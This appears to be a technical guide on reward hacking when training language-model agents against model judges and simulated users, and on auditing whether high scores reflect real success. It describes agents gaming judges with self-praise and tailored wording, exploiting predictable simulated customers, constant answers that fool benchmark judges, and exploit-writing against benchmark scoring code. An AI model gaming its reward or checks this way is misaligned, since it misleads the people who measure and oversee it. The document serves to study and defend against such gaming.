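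A better judge reduces many kinds of error at once, but it may cost more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say their reference judge costs 20 times as much as their training judge. But size and price are poor guides to quality. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with their frontier panel on medical answers, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of criteria and the 120-billion-parameter version on 92.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is somewhat larger than GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 61.9%, and nearly all of its errors were undeserved credit. Comparing a few candidates on a thousand answers before training costs little compared with a ruined run.

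*Rubric Dropout* changes the rubric instead of the judge. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed version of what people want. For instance, if every rubric includes "well organised", a model can earn those points by opening each answer with a tidy list, whatever the content. *Rubric Dropout* therefore ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a question, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

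The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 and had the reference judge score them on separate benchmarks. These are average scores late in training:

| Model size | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

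Dropping criteria helped in five of the six comparisons, but it only slowed the decline. The largest model's science score peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric and 69.8 with half of it. When several criteria repeat the same requirement, dropping them independently usually leaves at least one in place. With three copies and a 50% dropout rate, all three are dropped only one time in eight. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved results further.

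Dropout probably does little against a sentence like "The response meets the rubric criteria", because it still applies to whichever half of the rubric remains. It would therefore make sense to combine dropout, which discourages tricks aimed at particular criteria, with quoted evidence, which discourages general assurances.

The late scores in the table are also far below the earlier peaks, so stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did. The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within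 100 steps of the peak in the frontier panel's scores.

First training the model to match a teacher's token probabilities reduced self-praise more than any other change to training here, but it requires a stronger teacher whose probabilities the designer can read. It also removes only one source of the habit. The model in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* learned its empty openings during reinforcement learning, and a model that starts without bad habits can still learn to produce whatever its judge overrates.

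Designers who have examples of what people really wrote may not need a judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to supply the next line of an everyday conversation. When a judge rewarded similarity to the real line, the reward rose throughout training, but the model became wordy and over-accommodating. In blind comparisons with the real lines, two people never preferred this model's lines, though they had preferred the untrained model's 36.5% of the time. Training the model directly to make the real lines more probable left it no judge to persuade, and people then preferred its lines 47% to 50% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. The judge was as small as the model it trained, so a better one might have done less damage.

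## Training agents against simulated users and simulated worlds

A judge reads a finished answer once, but a simulated user or narrator replies after every action, so the agent can also influence what it finds out along the way. In the vault game, the model playing the guard might let slip where the owner hides the key. The agent would then open the vault with a real key, and every record would be accurate, including the ground-truth state showing the gold in its bag. But the agent would have won through a slip that a real guard might never make.

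### One model as both world and judge

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, write one turn of this kind of training as

yₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ ), then xₜ₊₁ ~ u( · | c, Hₜ, yₜ )

where Hₜ is the conversation so far, yₜ is the agent's message, xₜ₊₁ is the simulated user's reply and c describes the task. Training changes the agent π but leaves the simulator u alone, so a mistake that the simulator makes on the first day is still there on the last.

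Simia, the method in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, uses one model to write every reply the agent receives and to assign the final reward. In its reinforcement learning experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini simulates an office computer, or the customers and booking systems of an airline or a shop. Its prompt contains the available tools, the expected format of replies, one sample run and the history so far. When the agent calls a tool, for example to add a calendar event, o4-mini writes what the tool would have returned. When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, o4-mini reads the history and assigns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

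When the same model simulates the world and scores the run, an early mistake can make the final score wrong. If the simulator reports that an email was sent even though the address was wrong, the history contains a false confirmation, which the model later relies on for scoring.

The agent's requests also influence what the simulator invents. In one of the paper's examples, the agent asks for a customer's details. The sample run doesn't include them, so the simulator makes up an address, a date of birth and a credit card. In such cases, the prompt for the airline and shop tasks tells the simulator to generate reasonable results from the agent's query. Similarly, an agent at the vault might get a key just by looking for one under the doormat.

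The scoring prompt for office tasks warns o4-mini not to pass a run merely because the agent claimed to have finished. The paper gives no error rate for these verdicts, but it does test the trained agents outside the simulation. These are the success rates of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on office tasks in the real environment:

| Training | Tasks with two apps | Tasks with three apps |
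|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| In the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| In the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Much of what the agent learned in the simulation was evidently useful outside it. Its lead over an agent trained in the real environment is less certain. The published percentages imply that the two task sets had only 51 and 55 tasks, so the lead amounts to about two tasks in one set and three in the other. Training also lasted only 64 steps, which may be too few for an agent to discover an exploit and come to depend on it.

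The researchers think the simulation helped by giving better feedback. The real software returned a short, fixed error message, while o4-mini generated messages that identified the specific problem, such as a proposed meeting overlapping with a lunch break. This feedback helps an agent learn, but the agent could also come to rely on hints that real software never provides.

Developers accept these risks mainly because every real environment needs its own tools, data and scoring code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated text worlds, describes a compromise in which a language model writes the world as a program, and the program determines what each action does. This makes results reproducible and enforces the rules more strictly, but it requires a domain with precise rules. The survey's overview of the field lists programs that simulate websites,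 software and games, but none that simulate social behaviour. Simulated users are therefore likely to remain language models even where code runs the rest of the environment.

### Games that give away the answer

Tajwar and colleagues discuss environment hacking in the four groups of games that a language model runs: twenty questions, Guess My City, customer service and a murder mystery. The model can give the agent wrong information or report a success that never happened.

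Twenty questions is the easiest of the four games to protect. Code accepts only "Yes", "No" or "Goal reached" as a reply, and discards the run if the model doesn't produce one of these within five attempts. The model can still announce success too early, so a separate call to GPT-4o-mini checks the agent's guess. The other three games need free-form replies, so the separate judge is their main protection. In the murder mystery, the environment is instructed to announce "Goal reached" after any final accusation, so only the judge checks whether the detective named the murderer.

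In the Guess My City run about Camagüey, the environment named the city, which its prompt forbade under any circumstances, and the judge still passed the run. In the published example of the judge's prompt, the judge is given only the agent's latest message and checks whether it names the right city. If the judge received the same kind of input here, it couldn't have detected that the environment had revealed the name.

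Code could have caught this leak by searching each reply for the city's name before passing it to the agent, but it would miss a clue that fits only one city. In customer service, the secret is an explanation, such as a refrigerator door left ajar, which a simulated customer could give away in many ways.

The three hacked runs among 200 successes amount to 1.5%, though with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4%. Even a low rate matters because the researchers generated 20 attempts at most tasks and used the success with the fewest turns as the preferred training example. A leaked answer can end a game early, so this choice probably favours runs with leaks. If all 20 attempts succeeded and each had a 1.5% chance of containing a leak, 26% of tasks would have at least one run with a leak.

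Tajwar and colleagues argue that nobody can remove this kind of hacking completely, and that readers should allow for the environment's errors when interpreting success rates. Using a stronger model helped, as the researchers never saw GPT-4o give away an answer, but they couldn't afford to use it throughout. GPT-4o-mini also made mistakes that hurt the agent, such as treating Kiev and Kyiv as different cities.

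### Ratings that rise faster than ability

An early experiment showed how training can widen the gap between a model's ratings and people's. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to play characters with private social goals, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved its goal. The small model learned from highly rated conversations, first between GPT-4 agents and then between copies of itself. GPT-4 and human raters then scored the agents on a set of difficult tasks:

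| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral 7B | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

By GPT-4's ratings, the small model had almost caught up, but by the human raters' it was still nearly a full point behind. GPT-4 overrated both agents, the trained one by more than twice as much, and the gap grew as training went on.

People also rated the trained model above the original, so some of the improvement was real. But this method only selected good conversations to imitate. Reinforcement learning makes many more attempts and adjusts the agent after each batch, so it has more chances to find behavior the evaluator overrates.

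### Why a predictable user is easier to exploit

Scoring with code removes the language-model evaluator but not the simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds customer-service tasks in which the agent has to change a database, for example by booking business travel within a company's expense rules. The database rejects changes that break its rules, and a run succeeds only if the final records match the target, so an agent can't earn the reward by claiming to have made a booking. The simulated customer is the only part of the environment played by a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

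The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model under two conditions that differed only in the customer's temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. At 0.1, the customer gives nearly the same reply whenever the agent writes the same thing, while at 1.0 its replies vary much more.

The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned higher rewards and improved faster. It kept scoring well on a separate benchmark when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less during training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

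Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent had learned to exploit the customer's predictable phrasing, perhaps by asking questions that drew out extra hints. They infer this from the scores and show no conversations in which it happened. An agent that had become used to one customer's way of talking, without getting unfair help, might produce the same curves. In either case, the agent had learned something that works with one model and not with another.

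A simple calculation shows why low temperature makes exploitation easier. Treat the customer's reply as a single choice between a hint and a plain answer, although a real model chooses one token at a time. The probability of a hint is then

P(hint) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature and d measures how strongly the model favours the hint, given the agent's wording. Suppose that the agent's usual wording gives d = −1 and a slightly different wording gives d = +1.

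| Temperature | Hint after the usual wording | Hint after the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

At low temperature, a small change in the agent's wording turns a customer who almost never gives hints into one who almost always does. Training can reinforce the new wording quickly because it works nearly every time. At the higher temperature, the same change increases hints less, and the agent still has to handle the 27% of conversations in which the customer gives none.

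Raising the simulated customer's temperature to 1.0 makes its replies noisier but doesn't change which wordings it responds to, so the new wording still earns reward and training will still favour it. Zeng and colleagues call the higher temperature only an initial step. They also suggest using different models as customers, giving them varied personalities and having them interrupt.

Tajwar and colleagues set the temperature of their environments to 0 so that they could compare agents fairly. That is reasonable for testing, but the results with DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest using a higher temperature if the same environment also trains an agent.

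*LOGIGEN*'s main result would be more convincing if different models had played the customer in training and testing. Its best agent succeeded in 79.5% of the benchmark's tasks, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both stages. Several of the models in the comparison, including GPT-5, faced GPT-4.1 instead. The agent did train at a temperature of 1.0, the safer setting in the experiment.

### Users who behave less like assistants

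Chat models are also unusually easy customers because they are so helpful. Phan and colleagues measured this by testing one agent, based on GPT-5.5, with different customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real people, but in 82% to 84% when any of three leading commercial models played the customer. With two small Qwen models that had no special training for the role, it succeeded about 48% of the time.

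The researchers therefore trained their own 9-billion-parameter simulated user, MIMESIS, on human conversations, some of which included people's accounts of why they sent each message. They also rewarded it for reproducing 13 kinds of behaviour found in real conversations, such as keeping a requirement secret, gradually changing the request or refusing to answer clarifying questions.

They then stopped training the simulator and used it to train agents. They tested the agents in eight environments, including three they hadn't trained in, and with nine simulated users new to the agents.

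| Training user | Average score with nine new users |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.10 |
| MIMESIS | 29.54 |
| MIMESIS, with coaching | 31.09 |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS improved the score with all nine users, by between 1.5 and 4.6 points. For the coaching, another model turned the simulated user's private thoughts and next message into advice on how the agent could have replied better. The coaching also raised the score with all nine new users, which suggests that it did not just teach the agent to please one particular simulator.

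These results are good evidence that the choice of training user affects how well an agent does with other users. They don't show which property of MIMESIS was responsible, because it differs from GPT-5.5 in difficulty, realism and variety. All nine test users were language models, so if they share a weakness that people don't have, an agent could exploit it and still appear to transfer well.

### Exploiting the rules or only the simulator

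When an agent in a simulated world finds an unexpected strategy, it may have discovered a real gap in the rules, or only a kind of description that the simulator scores too highly. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*.

The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations, on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents, as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell those cases in fictional worlds. The agent reads the rules and the scoring criteria, then writes a plan in ordinary English.

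Gemini 3 Flash scores the plan by matching the text to a fixed list of actions, using written rules to predict their effects, and calculating the points. The agent sees neither the list nor the rules. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch that forbids it, so the agent has to find another.

The trained agent, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, and 91% of its strategies matched at least one of them. The untrained model found 54% with the same number of sampled plans, so it could already recall or derive many of these loopholes. The trained agent did no better than the best method without training on the planted loopholes and their fictional versions.

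Because Gemini reads free text, a plan's wording might affect its score. One published plan for buying airline tickets cheaply includes the claim that the traveller "achieves a high-reward score" with significant savings and a safe arrival. The environment awarded points for savings and arrival, but the plan's text only claims these outcomes. The paper doesn't report whether Gemini gave the plan credit for the claims.

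The researchers first checked the simulator by asking people whether it had interpreted plans correctly. Eight annotators reviewed 64 plans, two annotators per plan, drawn from all the historical systems and different stages of training. They accepted the recorded actions as a reasonable reading in 115 of 128 judgments (89.8%). That figure includes 18 plans for which Gemini had recorded no actions, and both annotators accepted that reading every time. For the 46 plans with recorded actions, both annotators accepted the reading in 34 cases (74%).

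This check covers only the first of Gemini's three steps. The annotators didn't see the predicted effects or the score, so they couldn't have noticed if Gemini identified the right actions but relied on an inflated claim about savings. The overall rate also doesn't show whether misreadings became more common during training or tended to raise scores. Even a few misreadings could matter if the agent learned to cause them.

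In the second test, the researchers checked whether the agent could predict the simulator's preferences. They collected 441 pairs of plans. Both plans in a pair were written in response to the same prompt, but only one had scored points. They showed each pair to the agent's model in both orders and asked which plan the scoring system would rate higher. The model was right 53.7% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Its answers depended heavily on the order of the plans, with an accuracy of 66.0% when the higher-scoring plan came first and 41.5% when it came second.

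The agent's near-random answers on this test don't favour either explanation, that it understood the rules or that it exploited the simulator's preferences. Liu and colleagues take them as evidence that it wasn't just exploiting those preferences, but training reinforces wording that scores well whether or not the agent could pick that wording out in a comparison. The scores are also supposed to follow from the rules, so an agent that understood the rules should have done well on the test too.

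The match with historical loopholes is better evidence, because regulators identified those loopholes without Gemini. Gemini also did the matching, but its decisions agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. This shows that most of the strategies concern real loopholes, but not that they deserved their scores. A more direct test would remove every claim about results from the plans, have a different model score both versions, and check which plans lose points.

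### Combining the protections

These experiments support four protections, each of which leaves a different problem unsolved:

| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for rewards | Reward for merely claiming success | A simulated user gives too much help |
| Varied simulators | Reliance on one model's habits | The models share a weakness |
| A separate success check | Many false announcements of success | The checker can't see how the agent got the answer |
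| Tests with unseen simulators | Mistaking a narrow skill for a general one | The unseen simulator has the same weakness |

Where code can't supply the reward, a separate check that covers the whole conversation is worth adding. Running it only when the environment reports success avoids an extra call on every turn.

The designer can also limit what a simulated user knows. *LOGIGEN* gives its simulated customers their goals but not the tool names, internal identifiers or solution steps, so they can't reveal those details. The vault guard's prompt should include the key's location only if the guard would know it. If so, the designer should decide in advance what could persuade the guard to reveal it.

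Varied simulators help because a trick that works on one model may fail on others. Suppose a speech persuades one guard model 90% of the time and three others 10% of the time, while honest negotiation succeeds 40% of the time with all four. If the agent trains with only the first guard, the speech is the better policy. If each game uses one of the four guards at random, the speech succeeds only 30% of the time on average, so honest negotiation is better.

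This protection weakens if the agent can recognise which guard it is talking to. It can then give the speech to the first guard and negotiate honestly with the others, for an average of 52.5%. Language models often have recognisable styles, so mixing models may only teach the agent to save each trick for the model it works on. Varying each guard's personality and way of speaking makes recognition harder.

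The designer should also keep at least one guard model out of training and test against it regularly. With the low-temperature customer in *LOGIGEN*, the decline appeared only in tests with GPT-4.1, not in the training reward or in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2. If the designer uses tests against the held-out guard to decide when to stop training, the chosen agent will be one that happens to do well with that guard, so the final test needs another guard that wasn't used to choose the agent.

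## Checking whether high scores reflect success

Testing an agent with an unfamiliar guard can show that its success depends on one model, but not how many of its recorded successes were real. The designer has to audit the environment and the saved runs to find that out. The tests that need the fewest resources come first below, because an environment that fails one of them needs repair before anyone runs the rest.

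| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Submit empty or constant answers | Tasks that reward doing nothing | Wording crafted for the judge |
| Reword saved runs without changing the actions | Verdicts that depend on wording | Evidence that the judge misreads every time |
| Regrade with a reference judge | Errors peculiar to the training judge | Errors that both judges make |
| Regrade without credit for claims | Credit for self-praise and promised content | False content written out in full |
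| Run the agent with a new adjudicator | Habits that work on one model | Weaknesses that most models share |
| Have people read a sample weighted towards high scores | Tricks nobody expected | Very rare tricks, and tricks that also fool people |

Rewording and regrading both need the original text, so the designer should save every run in full, along with the judge's exact prompt.

### Empty and constant answers

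The first test replaces the agent with a program that always returns the same thing, such as a blank message. At the vault, this program should never get the gold.

Real benchmarks have failed this test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program returning empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty reply to these as a success.

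A constant answer can also be designed to fool the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues gave the same response to every question in three benchmarks judged by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% against a reference model's answers, compared with 57.5% for the best verified result from a real model at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

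That response imitated the layout of the judge's own form, so the judge wrongly treated part of it as the material to be compared. An automatic search then made the response more effective. Fixed responses that contained only self-praise or a request to win had win rates below 1%, so auditors who tested only those would have found no problem with the benchmark.

Auditors have since begun to attack benchmarks much more actively. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) include a test with a do-nothing agent in a 30-question checklist and treat any task where that agent scores above zero as flawed. They also built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code and write an exploit for it. On nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, the exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The main flaws were in the surrounding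 code rather than in a model judge. Some scoring scripts, for instance, relied on files that the agent could change.

Repairs were often superficial. After one round of patches, almost all of the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, the hack rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds, the rate was below 10% on those four and zero on two of them. Patches did little for riskier designs, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

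The judge needs a similar test. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes giving a judge two identical answers and counting any preference as an error. Identical pairs of ordinary text test the judging, and blank pairs test how the software handles odd input. A useless judge that calls every comparison a tie would pass this test, so the designer should also include pairs where one answer is clearly better.

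### Rewording saved runs

Next, the designer changes only the agent's wording in saved runs and asks the judge for new verdicts. The judgment flip rate from *Gaming the Judge* measures how many of the runs that the judge had correctly failed now pass. When the designer replays a narrator's turns this way, each new ruling should use the same records and die roll as the original.

Adding confident claims to a run tests for tricks the designer already knows about. Rewriting the run in plain language can also expose unknown tricks, because it removes whatever phrasing the agent has learned. If 30 of 100 passing runs fail after this rewriting, those 30 deserve a closer look.

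A plain rewrite may delete information the judge needs, so the designer should include some runs known to be real successes to check for this. A judge's verdicts also vary by chance, and the designer can measure that variation by resubmitting some runs unaltered.

### Regrading with a reference judge

A reference judge grades the same saved answers as the training judge. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) first used GPT-5.5 as its only judge, then had judges from four providers rescore the same answers. The answers didn't change, so any difference in scores came from the judges, including differences caused by a preference for models from their own provider.

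During training, the designer should repeat this comparison regularly. Yang and colleagues did so every 20 steps in their study of rubric dropout. If P is the average score from the training judge and R is the average from the reference judge, the score gap is

gap = P − R

The overclaim fraction, O, is the share of all rubric criteria that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects. Call the share with the opposite disagreement U. If every criterion counts equally, then

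gap = O − U

For the largest model, trained on medical questions without dropout, the training judge accepted 87.7% of criteria at step 600, while the reference judge accepted 48.7%. The 39.0-point gap is the difference between the 41.5% of criteria that only the training judge accepted (overclaimed) and the 2.5% that only the reference judge accepted (underclaimed). The reference judge therefore rejected almost half of the criteria that the training judge accepted.

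A large gap could just mean that the reference judge is stricter. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore its size and look for scores that move in opposite directions, which a constant difference in strictness can't cause. In that medical run, both scores rose until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. The reference score then fell while the training judge's score rose to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 points to 44. Even this pattern isn't proof, because the reference judge's errors could change as the agent's writing changes.

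### Why a reference judge can repeat the error

Two judges can make the same mistake because they lack the same evidence. *GroundEval* (2026) describes an agent that denied a colleague had created a page in the company's online workspace. The agent had never opened the page that would have proved it wrong. Two frontier judges scored its answer 0.90 and 0.85, and one credited it with checking all of that day's activity. Both had seen only the question and the answer, so a third judge with the same input might well have agreed.

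Judges also share errors when they have all the information they need. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, each already labelled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates that the nine judges provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones. A third of the questions were those on which people disagreed most, so judges may share fewer errors on clearer tasks.

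More accurate judges can have even more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Choosing judges from different providers made little difference to this correlation.

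If two judges are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, a reference judge like these would miss about 60% of a similar judge's errors. The correlation between frontier judges and the study's small open models was only 0.07. At the accuracies Hossain and colleagues report, a frontier judge would miss only about one in seven of a small model's errors. A strong reference judge is therefore much better at catching a weak training judge's errors than those of another strong judge.

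These figures come from ordinary answers, and an agent trained to exploit a judge may produce a different pattern. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of examples with trusted labels. The designer can use these examples to count how often the reference judge is wrong when the training judge is wrong. It also helps to give the reference judge evidence that the training judge lacked, such as the page the agent never opened.

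### Removing credit for claims

Regrading can also show how much of a score came from the agent's statements about its own answer. For its final results, *OPD Before RL* had GPT-4o-mini give two verdicts on each criterion. The first was whether an ordinary grader would mark the criterion as met. The second was whether the answer still met it after the judge ignored self-praise, copied criteria and plans that the answer never carried out. If a specific passage could satisfy the criterion, the judge again had to quote that passage.

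The difference between the two verdicts measures how much credit the agent got for its claims alone. In the paper's clearest case of self-praise, a similar regrading cut the average score by about half.

The prompt tells the judge not to discount real evidence in an answer because the answer also contains a boast. It also tells the judge not to penalise ordinary mistakes or invented facts, which keeps the measurement specific to empty claims.

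The designer should regrade every answer. The researchers used a keyword search on answers from training, but a search like that would miss an agent that praises itself in an unusual way.

### Changing the adjudicator

Regrading a run can't undo the adjudicator's influence on what happened in it, such as a hint about the key that it gave while playing a guard. The agent has to play again with the guard played by a model that wasn't used in training. *LOGIGEN* tested its agents this way, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

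If the score falls sharply under a new judge, the agent depended on something particular to the old one. A steady score is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the new judge can miss a learned shortcut. Arena-Hard's judge seems to have missed one in Wang and colleagues' biased-judge experiments.

### How many runs people should read

The highest-scoring runs are the most worth reading, because successful exploits are concentrated there. Wang and colleagues used this to date the start of hacking in their experiments to the first step at which the extra reward from the bias was large and the shortcut was also common among the top-scoring answers. If runs are scored only as pass or fail, Zhu and colleagues' advice to inspect outliers is useful. For example, an agent that succeeds only on difficult tasks may have found a shortcut.

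The choice of sample limits what an audit can conclude. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures, so it could estimate how often those benchmarks reject real successes, but not how often they accept failures. Reading only passed runs has the opposite limitation. Two groups of people labelled the runs in that study without seeing each other's labels or the model judges' verdicts, which is a good practice. Reviewers should also look at the actions and results before the agent's account, because a confident account can mislead people too.

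If a share r of runs contains an exploit, and readers always recognise it, the number of random runs they must read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), or roughly 3/r

| Share of runs with the exploit | Runs to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If readers recognise only half of the exploits they see, these numbers roughly double.

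*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used automatic rules to flag runs in which agents exploited the scoring or the task set-up, then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. The check found three false alarms and no missed exploits. But by the calculation above, finding no exploits in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with exploits in up to 5.8% of all unflagged runs, almost ten times the 0.6% exploit rate that the rules measured for DeepSeek-V3.

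Reading high scores first can save a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain an exploit, and 80 of those are among the 1,000 highest scores. For a 95% chance of finding an exploit, readers would need to check about 36 random runs from the top group, instead of 299 from the whole set. Those 36 runs provide almost no information about the other 9,000, so the designer should also sample those at random. The overall exploit rate can then be estimated by weighting each group's rate by its size.

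Repeated verdicts on the same comparisons don't enlarge the sample. When ten judges each vote on 100 comparisons, there are 1,000 votes but still only 100 comparisons. Hossain and colleagues found that treating the votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of tests where counting each comparison once did not. Similarly, ten attempts at one vault should not be counted as attempts at ten different vaults.

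### Why a correct average is not enough

Suppose people label 200 runs and find that 80 succeeded. The designer compares these labels with the judge's verdicts before and after adding a defence, such as warning the judge not to trust the agent's account.

| | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes passed, out of 80 | 74 | 66 |
| Failures passed, out of 120 | 26 | 12 |
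| Judged success rate | 50% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 21.7% | 10% |
| Recall | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Runs misjudged | 32 | 26 |

After the defence, the judged success rate is within one point of the true 40%, but the judge still gets 26 runs wrong. The rate is close only because the judge rejects 14 successes and accepts 12 failures, so the errors nearly cancel.

That balance disappears when the agent gets better or worse. Let J be recall minus the false positive rate. Then

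judged success rate = false positive rate + J × true success rate

After the defence, J is 0.725. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time would be judged successful 17% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would be judged successful 68% of the time, so a real difference of 70 points would look like 51. Many judges are much less discriminating. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports values of J from 0.09 to 0.67 for models judging whether written reasoning led to the right answer. At 0.09, a real improvement of ten points would raise the judged rate by less than one point.

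Training makes the problem worse because it reinforces individual runs. Suppose 15 failed runs contain the same reassuring sentence, and the 12 failures the judge accepted are all among them. The judge then accepts 80% of failures that contain the sentence. If the agent learns to put it in every failed run, the judge will accept 96 of the 120 failures. If nothing else changes, the judged success rate rises to 81% while the true rate stays at 40%.

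The designer could try to correct the judged rate by rearranging the formula. With the error rates measured earlier, this gives exactly 40% for the original runs but 98% for the runs with the reassuring sentence. The false positive rate in those runs has risen from 10% to 80%, so the old measurement no longer applies, and the designer needs new labels for runs by the agent being scored.

### Telling persuasion from ordinary error

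Judges make plenty of mistakes that have nothing to do with the agent's wording, such as misreading a small date in a screenshot. To separate these from persuasion, the designer can compare failed runs from early and late in training, in their original wording and rewritten plainly. A second judge then grades the original versions. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Share of failed runs that the judge passes | Early in training | Late in training |
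|---|---|---|
| Training judge, original wording | 10% | 35% |
| Training judge, plain wording | 9% | 11% |
| Different judge, original wording | 10% | 14% |

The error has grown with training, mostly disappears when the wording changes, and is much smaller with another judge. Together, these results are strong evidence that the agent has learned wording that persuades the training judge. If the late runs still passed 34% of the time in plain wording, a better explanation would be that the agent's failures had become harder to recognise. If the second judge also passed 35% of the late runs in their original wording but few of the plain ones, the agent would have found wording that persuades both judges.

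In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, wrong credits became a larger share of all new credits when a weak judge supplied the reward. The medical agent trained with that judge also lost a quarter of its improvement on a separate benchmark between steps 200 and 450. The growing share of wrong credits is suggestive, but many of the judge's errors involved partly met or loosely related criteria, so it doesn't show that the agent had learned to persuade the judge.

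### When to withhold a result

A flawed score can still be worth publishing if readers know whether it is too high or too low. In *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, two model judges examined all 1,393 runs for signs of gaming, such as weakened tests or empty patches. They found these signs in at most 1.5% of judged runs for five of the seven agents. For the other two, based on Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1, the paper reports pass rates of 22.1% and 31.7% but describes them as looser upper bounds on what the agents achieved.

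An upper bound is less useful for ranking agents. Suppose two agents both succeed 40% of the time and the judge has the same recall for both. If the judge's false positive rate is 10% for one agent and 22% for the other, the second will score about seven points higher. A designer who can't rule out an error of that size shouldn't report that one agent is seven points better.

The designer should also not present a score as evidence of ability if a do-nothing program matches it, if the reference score was falling while the training score rose, or if people have found an exploit but don't yet know how common it is. If the designer can identify every run affected by the exploit from the logs, they can instead publish the score with those runs counted as failures, next to the original. Thaman reports task success and exploit rates separately, because an agent can get the right answer and still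 exploit the scoring.

After repairing the environment, the designer should attack it again and rerun the agent before publishing a new score. The second round of BenchJack attacks succeeded often enough that the designer can't assume blocking one exploit solves the problem.
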